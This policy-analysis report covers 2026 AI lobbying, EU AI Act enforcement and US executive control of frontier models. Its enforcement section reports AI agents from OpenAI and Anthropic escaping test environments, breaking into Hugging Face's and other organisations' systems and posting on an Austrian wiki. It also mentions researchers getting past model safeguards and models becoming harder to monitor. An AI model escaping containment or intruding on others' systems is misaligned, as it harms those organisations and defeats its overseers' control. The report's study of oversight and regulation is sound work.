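| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican | Ricketts won |

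In the New York race, the side that favoured regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lost. Its spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety and told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Bores had co-written New York's frontier AI law, so his defeat may discourage other legislators from writing one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

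The networks' overall win rates mean little because a network can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Crypto and AI super PACs together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

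Republicans did badly across the country, so the defeats of candidates like Graham and Flint don't prove that voters were punishing AI money. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Both findings can be true because an issue can matter to voters without being their main concern.

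Local votes were much clearer. In 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, the side opposing development won, and Mills quotes a Stanford law professor who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Democrats who had campaigned against data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). However, someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on how a government should test AI models.

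Campaign money can also influence legislation without winning elections. A legislator may drop a bill to keep a super PAC out of the next race, and that influence won't show up in election results. But legislators should find the threat less frightening after super PACs have lost so many competitive races.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A company can also draft a bill and ask legislators to introduce it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, organisations that evaluate models would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

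The court requirement is better justified than the critics' complaint suggests. Conner and others want judges to review government action against AI models, and in June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without going to court first. But a regulator can rarely prove that a catastrophe is imminent, especially for a model that nobody outside the company has used. A court could instead check whether the government had followed published criteria, which would restrain officials without requiring them to prove that disaster was nearly certain.

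The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic responded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The leak allowed critics to object before any member of Congress had adopted the text. Companies often draft legislation, partly because they know the technology, and legislators are free to change what they receive. The practice is more worrying when nobody knows who wrote the first version, because that version determines what everyone else argues about.

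### American pressure on European rules

Technology companies have asked the US government to help them against European regulators. According to LobbyControl, Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, said in February 2025 that the company would seek President Trump's help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. Within days Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology companies.

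| When | American threat or penalty | European decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Threat of tariffs over digital rules, and visa limits for foreign officials accused of censoring Americans | The Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million in April |
| August and September 2025 | Threat of new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules | The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology |
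| December 2025 | Threat to restrict European service companies, and visa bans on a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners | The bans followed a €120 million fine on X. In January the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok |
| March 2026 | Fear of retaliation | The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine on Google |

The EU has therefore kept its main digital laws and continued to enforce them, but with some hesitation. LobbyControl argues that the Commission postponed its Google fine to avoid retaliation. That is plausible, but it relies on press reports of a private decision. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the Commission would have fined Apple and Meta more in 2025 if it hadn't been negotiating over tariffs.

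Canada gave way much more clearly. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Canada depends far more on American trade than the EU does. It could also abandon the tax with a single announcement, while the Commission can't repeal a law without the European Parliament and national governments. But the Commission can delay a fine without a vote, so foreign pressure is more likely to weaken enforcement than legislation.

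The pressure also depends on American politics. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Parliament and the national governments passed the main change to the AI Act first. It postponed the act's high-risk duties but did not remove them. Uuk notes that in November 2026 the Commission was consulting on a template for the assessments that some users of high-risk AI will have to carry out.

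The proposed changes to the GDPR are more permanent, and legislators had not adopted them by May 2026. The main ones would:

- treat coded data as non-personal in the hands of a company that cannot reasonably identify the people in it, even if another company could;
- confirm that a company's legitimate interest can justify using personal data to develop AI;
- require companies to report only data breaches that pose a high risk to people, and give them 96 hours instead of 72;
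- make cookie pop-ups easier to refuse, and stop sites from asking again for six months.

The last of these would help users more than advertisers, so not everything in the package is what the industry wanted. Meta complained that the package "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of Europe's digital rules.

Critics still see the industry's influence in the proposal. LobbyControl found that 114 of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops that preceded it were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. It also found that the package closely matched the demands of technology lobby groups. Less than two weeks after Draghi's report singled out the GDPR and the AI Act, Meta had organised an open letter that claimed to represent European businesses. At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with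 it.

There was also a practical argument for delaying the AI Act that didn't depend on lobbying. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) explains that companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the standards bodies had not finished writing them. A small maker of hiring software would have had to meet the duties without knowing what an inspector would accept.

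Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, suggests judging the package by who gains and who loses from each change, which is more useful than asking who wanted it. Some changes save work without reducing anyone's protection, such as the proposed single website for reporting security incidents, which companies now have to report separately under several laws. Other changes benefit one group at another's expense. If companies can use coded data more freely, they may build better products, while the people in the data face a greater risk of discrimination.

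The Commission said that its package would keep the same standard of protection for fundamental rights, but it published no full impact assessment to support this, arguing that one would take too long. Bruegel finds the opposite mistake in earlier proposals, because none of the impact assessments for 14 major digital initiatives since 2019 mentioned that a new rule might slow growth. The Commission seems reluctant to admit that anyone loses from its proposals, whether they add rules or remove them.

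Bruegel adds that the GDPR makes data more expensive for European companies partly by design. Lowering that cost might be a good idea, but it would reduce privacy as well as paperwork.

### Playing jurisdictions against each other

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game that governments and companies play in turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply with the rule or evade it. If they evade it, the regulator either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, which may drive a company out of the market. The result can be no rule, full compliance, partial evasion or the company leaving the market.

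Regulating is harder when many governments do it at once. Each wants investment as well as protection, and a company can tell one government that another is offering better terms. Lancieri and colleagues think this could lead to one of four outcomes: separate national rules that companies can tolerate, harmonised rules, one powerful jurisdiction's rules spreading everywhere, or markets so divided that companies need a different product for each. They expect something close to the last, with countries insisting on their own rules for matters such as computing power and training data but cooperating where they benefit. They consider a Brussels effect for AI, in which EU rules spread abroad, unlikely in the near future.

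Since 2025, companies have also increasingly asked their home governments to threaten regulators. This can work even if the law stays the same. Suppose a rule costs a company €200 million a year to obey, and the fine for breaking it is €1 billion. If the company thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being fined in any year, breaking the rule has an expected cost of €300 million a year, so it complies. If foreign pressure cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to €100 million, and the company breaks the rule.

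Lancieri and colleagues also write that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR. Ireland's slow and sometimes lenient handling of Meta fits that claim, but its many large fines do not. Ireland also has economic reasons to go easy on these companies, even without lobbying.

### How to tell capture from persuasion

Some definitions of capture are too broad to be useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. That definition would include a company correcting an official's arithmetic. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a rule giving an industry what it wanted is not enough to show capture either, because the industry may have been right.

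A more useful test is whether officials would have made the same decision if someone with no financial interest had given them the same evidence. Dated drafts of a law and records of every meeting about it would help researchers apply this test. If a clause changed after a company met with officials, researchers could check what reason the officials gave, whether anyone tested the company's claim, and whether independent experts had made the same argument. The claim that standards for the AI Act were missing would pass, because anyone could confirm it.

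The EU will face another test when the postponed duties fall due. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU delays the duties again, it will need a new reason. If that reason is another company demand that nobody has checked, the second delay would be much better evidence of capture than the first.

To test whether foreign pressure delays enforcement, researchers could compare how long the Commission takes to fine companies from different countries after its investigators have finished their work. The same laws apply to American companies, to TikTok and AliExpress from China, and to Booking from the Netherlands. If only the American cases stall, and they stall during trade talks, the complexity of the cases would be a poor explanation for the delays.

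## Does the EU AI Act bind frontier developers?

The AI Act has imposed legal duties on frontier developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to punish them for breaking those duties since August 2026. The postponement of the act's high-risk duties did not affect the duties for general-purpose models. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or a formal case. Its first two cases may depend on whether the act covers what a company does before it releases a model.

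### Which models face the strictest duties

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's guide, describes two ways for a model to enter this stricter tier:

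- Its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.
- The Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers.

Engineers commonly estimate the amount of computation with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

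Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (invented figures) would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. With half as many parameters, it would take about 6 × 10²⁴, and the model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it.

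The training-compute threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission but can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. Below the threshold, the Commission must show that the model poses such a risk. The amount of computation used in training is a crude guide to what a model can do, but developers can estimate that amount before training begins.

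Once a model is in the stricter tier, Article 55 of the act requires its developer to:

1. evaluate the model, which includes having testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line.

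### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Much of that detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

Under the safety chapter, companies assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and develop, sell or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that the chapter also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them. A reckless company could therefore follow the code, at least until the AI Office challenged its justification.

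The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

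Companies have the same duties whether or not they sign the code of practice, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet them. Under *Article 55*, a company that hasn't signed must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law, because the same article reserves a formal presumption of conformity for companies that follow official European standards.

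The practical benefits of signing the EU's voluntary code of practice are probably larger than the legal ones. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That seems exaggerated, since Meta refused and the Commission has not publicly taken action against it for refusing. But the prospect of gentler treatment does put some pressure on companies to sign.

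### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can use increasingly severe measures against a developer. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main ones:

| Power | What it allows | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August, then OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | None announced |
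| Ordered mitigation | Make a developer meet its duties or reduce a risk | None announced |
| Restriction or recall | Limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it | None, though a spokesperson raised the possibility |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined at most €600 million, a smaller share of turnover than the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act allows. The €15 million limit is potentially much harsher for a small developer, as it would be 15 per cent of turnover for a company with €100 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

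The power to evaluate models could do the most to make regulators less dependent on what companies choose to tell them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Evaluators can also make the developer stop logging their activity, so that it is harder for the company to learn what the tests look for. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether that person has had contracts with the developer in the past year.

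The rules also protect developers. Before ordering changes, the Commission normally holds talks with the company, which can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a case if it finds, on a first look, that the developer has broken the act and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The US government did something similar to Anthropic in June, but the Commission's power comes with a published legal test and a named authority, which is much of what Conner and Ball want from Congress.

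The AI Office has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 people. In June, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on AI safety across the whole office at 40. That is about as many as the US Federal Trade Commission had working on privacy in 2019.

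If ten developers each released three systemic-risk models a year, a staff of 40 would have about 16 person-months for each model. That might be enough to check a company's paperwork, but seriously evaluating every model would take many more people. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts it appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), but most have university jobs. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could demand it.

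### The first test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left test environments and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had done the same to three organisations.

At the end of August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

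In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about another incident, in which the company's agents posted messages on an Austrian wiki. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If OpenAI took as long to tell the Commission, it may have broken its duty to report without undue delay. The date would therefore help show whether the reporting duty works, and the Commission has no obvious reason to keep it secret. On 11 September Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

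OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests to both companies. According to Uuk, the Commission was asking in November for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

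On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later the investigations had not opened, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

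The AI Office may open its cases within about six months of the first disclosure, which is fast by GDPR standards. Ireland's regulator took 41 months to produce a draft decision on TikTok. But a frontier developer may release a new model within those six months.

### Does the act cover testing before release?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), under which the act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, treats such models as outside the act, and some lawyers told Euronews that the exemption places testing outside it too. On this reading, a company whose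 unreleased model breaks into someone else's system may be liable under other laws, but not under the AI Act.

The opposite reading relies on the second duty in Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use (RGPD, *Article 55*). A developer could hardly meet that duty if it started only on release day. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

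However, the word "development" is inconclusive because it could refer to mistakes in training that cause harm only after release. The duty would then make sense even if the act did not cover testing.

Pistillo's paper contains a more promising argument for the Commission. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote it before the incidents for a legal commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The argument concerns models that a company uses in its own work but has not released. The act counts a system as in service when a company supplies it "for own use in the Union", and treats a model as on the market once the developer has built it into a system that is in service. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this exception does not cover models with systemic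 risk.

If this is right, the testing exemption ends when a company's staff start using the model for real work. That can be long before the public gets it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before release.

This argument has two weaknesses. Pistillo accepts that testing before any deployment, even an internal one, is probably exempt, so his reading would not help the Commission if the developer had not yet deployed the models. And an American developer could argue that it used a model only in California, not "in the Union". Pistillo replies that the act may still apply if staff in Europe use the model or its output, but a company could avoid this by preventing its European staff from using either.

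A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments more leniently than research aimed at a product. A small model that researchers train to study how deception arises would probably qualify. The exemption is unlikely to help OpenAI or Anthropic, because it would not cover a model that a company intends to sell.

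The exclusion in Article 2(8) also has an exception, for testing in real-world conditions. That exception does not seem to apply to these agents, even though they reached real companies' systems, because the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and the agents were supposed to stay inside.

The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved. According to Stan, OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two that broke into Hugging Face. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI was not testing it before release, so the exemption should not apply. The companies have the better argument for a model that nobody had released or used, but the Commission's case is stronger for one already on the market, because otherwise a developer could escape its duties at any time by calling its work a test.

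Both companies also signed the code, agreeing to assess risks during development. The code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine them just for breaking it, but a company that ignored it would find it hard to use its signature as proof that it obeyed the act.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that a fine would be retroactive. The duties already applied when the incidents happened, but the Commission had no power to fine developers until 2 August, and European law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on failures that continued after that date, such as a late report or an inadequate risk assessment that the company had not corrected.

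### Has the act changed what developers do?

The AI Office has been fairly active for a small regulator with new powers. It sent its first requests within a month of getting those powers and did not rely only on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to provide. But so far it is known to have used only its mildest powers.

The act has clearly changed some company behaviour. Developers publish summaries of their training data because the law requires it, although the AI Accountability Lab found many missing in August. OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about the Austrian wiki, which it would have had little reason to do without a duty to report. These practices give regulators and the public more information, but the information doesn't make a model safer unless someone acts on it.

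It is harder to show that the act has changed how companies test or contain their models. Several developers had written safety policies, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, before the act's duties applied. A company that tightened its test environments after the summer may also have done so because the incidents were embarrassing, or because California's frontier AI law explicitly covers risks from internal use. The Commission asked the companies what they had changed, and their replies might help, but it has not published them.

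The outcomes so far are discouraging. The incidents happened almost a year after the duties took effect, at companies that had signed the code. This suggests that the duties, without enforcement, did not prevent a serious failure, though nobody knows how many failures there would have been without them. Counting reported incidents will not measure progress well, because better reporting would raise the count. Independent evaluators could measure it better by running the same escape tests on each developer's new models every year.

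That would require the EU to check companies' claims for itself. Uuk reports that in November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify, for example, how much computation a developer used and what its evaluations found.

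### Which decision would show that the act binds

The most convincing result in the first cases would be an order requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to contain its models better during testing, followed by an inspection that confirmed the change. A commitment that the Commission had made binding would be equally convincing if it went beyond what the company had already announced. Either would show that the act can change how a developer works before release, probably at sites outside Europe.

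A fine would be weaker evidence that the Act binds developers. Alphabet has shown that a large company can absorb a fine of €403 million, and a developer might treat a similar sum as a research cost. Removing a model from the European market would certainly hurt, but the company could keep testing in the United States as before.

The Commission might also close the cases without a decision against either company. The act would have worked if the Commission closed them because the companies had changed their test environments and its evaluators had checked them. But if it closed them because testing is exempt, the act would not bind developers at the stage when these incidents happened, and legislators would have to amend it to cover testing.

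OpenAI or Anthropic would probably challenge a Commission order in the EU's courts. The challenge would not automatically suspend the order, whereas an appeal against an Irish privacy fine does suspend the fine. The company would have to obey during the case unless a judge agreed to suspend the order, as a judge in Dublin did for TikTok.

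## Who controls frontier AI in the United States?

The executive branch has more control over frontier AI than any other part of American government, although Congress has never passed a law giving it that job. In June 2026 the executive branch forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days, and it then persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. State laws require developers to publish safety plans and report some incidents, but they do not let state officials block a model. Congress has several bills on the subject but has passed none.

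### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

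| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the most duties | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
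| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois enacted a similar law in 2026 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

SB 53 rests on the theory that companies know the most about their models, so the state should let them design their own safety practices and require them to disclose the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to learn enough to write better rules later, but acknowledges that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Of Ziosi's dozen co-authors, one has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

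SB 53 depends heavily on what a developer promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If ambiguity is a good defence, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, just as companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission have a reason to write vague privacy policies.

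No penalty imposed under SB 53 is publicly known. The maximum of $1 million would hardly matter to a large developer, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes.

SB 53 also leaves a gap in incident reporting. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is hurt or if the model deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. A developer might therefore not have to report that its agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026.

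California may soon go further. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for emergency shutdowns and compulsory safety standards set by the state, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not yet law.

### The executive order against state laws

President Trump tried to stop the states before most of these laws took effect. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this hostility with 2023, when OpenAI openly called for the government to license powerful models.

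A president cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated or has authorised an agency to do so, and Congress has done neither for frontier AI. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue, for example, that California is regulating business in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

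The task force has had little success in court against frontier AI laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law, but that law covered discrimination by AI systems, not frontier AI. Colorado replaced it the following month, before a court had decided whether it was constitutional. No court has blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the December order did not stop Illinois from passing its own law. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but nobody can count how many.

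### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
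2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next and can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does.

The order's disclaimer of licensing is also narrow. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but a later clause expressly preserves the government's powers under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. A developer therefore could not have relied on the disclaimer in court when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement ten days later.

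The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money for the work.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but withdrew both models within hours. The department lifted the restriction on 1 July, and Anthropic restored the models.

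The directive concerned foreign use, but American customers lost access too, possibly because of export rules. Under those rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block everyone.

In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls unprecedented. The idea of controlling models was not entirely new, since the Biden administration had issued a rule covering the weights of some advanced models in January 2025. But the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

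The government's main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act is a reasonable basis for stopping a company from sending a model's weights abroad, but a weaker one for restricting foreign use of a model on an American server, which export controls have not traditionally covered, as Rozenshtein noted. The department has previously told cloud-computing companies that renting out computing power is a service, not an export.

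Anthropic would have found it hard to test this in court. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a company generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that officials misread the evidence. A lawsuit would also have taken time, and the restriction lasted less than three weeks.

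### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

About two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. OpenAI may have agreed with the government's concerns, but it had also just seen Anthropic lose its best products.

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In mid-October Conner wrote that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the EU, whose cybersecurity agency has been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI since September. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

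There may be good reasons to keep some of this process secret, since knowing exactly which attacks the National Security Agency tests for would help hackers. But the government could publish the rules for choosing trusted partners, the deadlines for its decisions and the procedure for disputing them without revealing the test questions. A fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on a similar proposal, with independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026).

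Responsibility within the executive is also unclear. The order divides the work between the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, but it was the Commerce Department that acted against Anthropic. The White House also has a Task Force for Super Intelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have urged Clayton to take a more comprehensive approach (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

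### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it sent the June letter. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work.

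The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

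The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any frontier developer, since they all train and update their own models. It would be a better reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier than to label the company a threat. A customer is free to reject a supplier's terms, but it is harder to say whether the government may punish the supplier for proposing them, and two courts have given Anthropic very different answers.

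Anthropic got judges to examine the government's reasons, which did not happen in June. But it waited months for the first ruling on whether the designations were lawful, and one of them still applied to the company at the end of the year.

### The bills in Congress

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws. In July they introduced a revised version of its frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Two other bipartisan proposals compete with the act.

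| Proposal | Main duties for developers | Who could restrict a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July, revised in November, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down a model | Department of Homeland Security | Announced in July, not passed |
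| SAFE AI Act | Safety plans, outside checks and incident reports | The federal government, in an emergency | Outline published in November, bill still to come |

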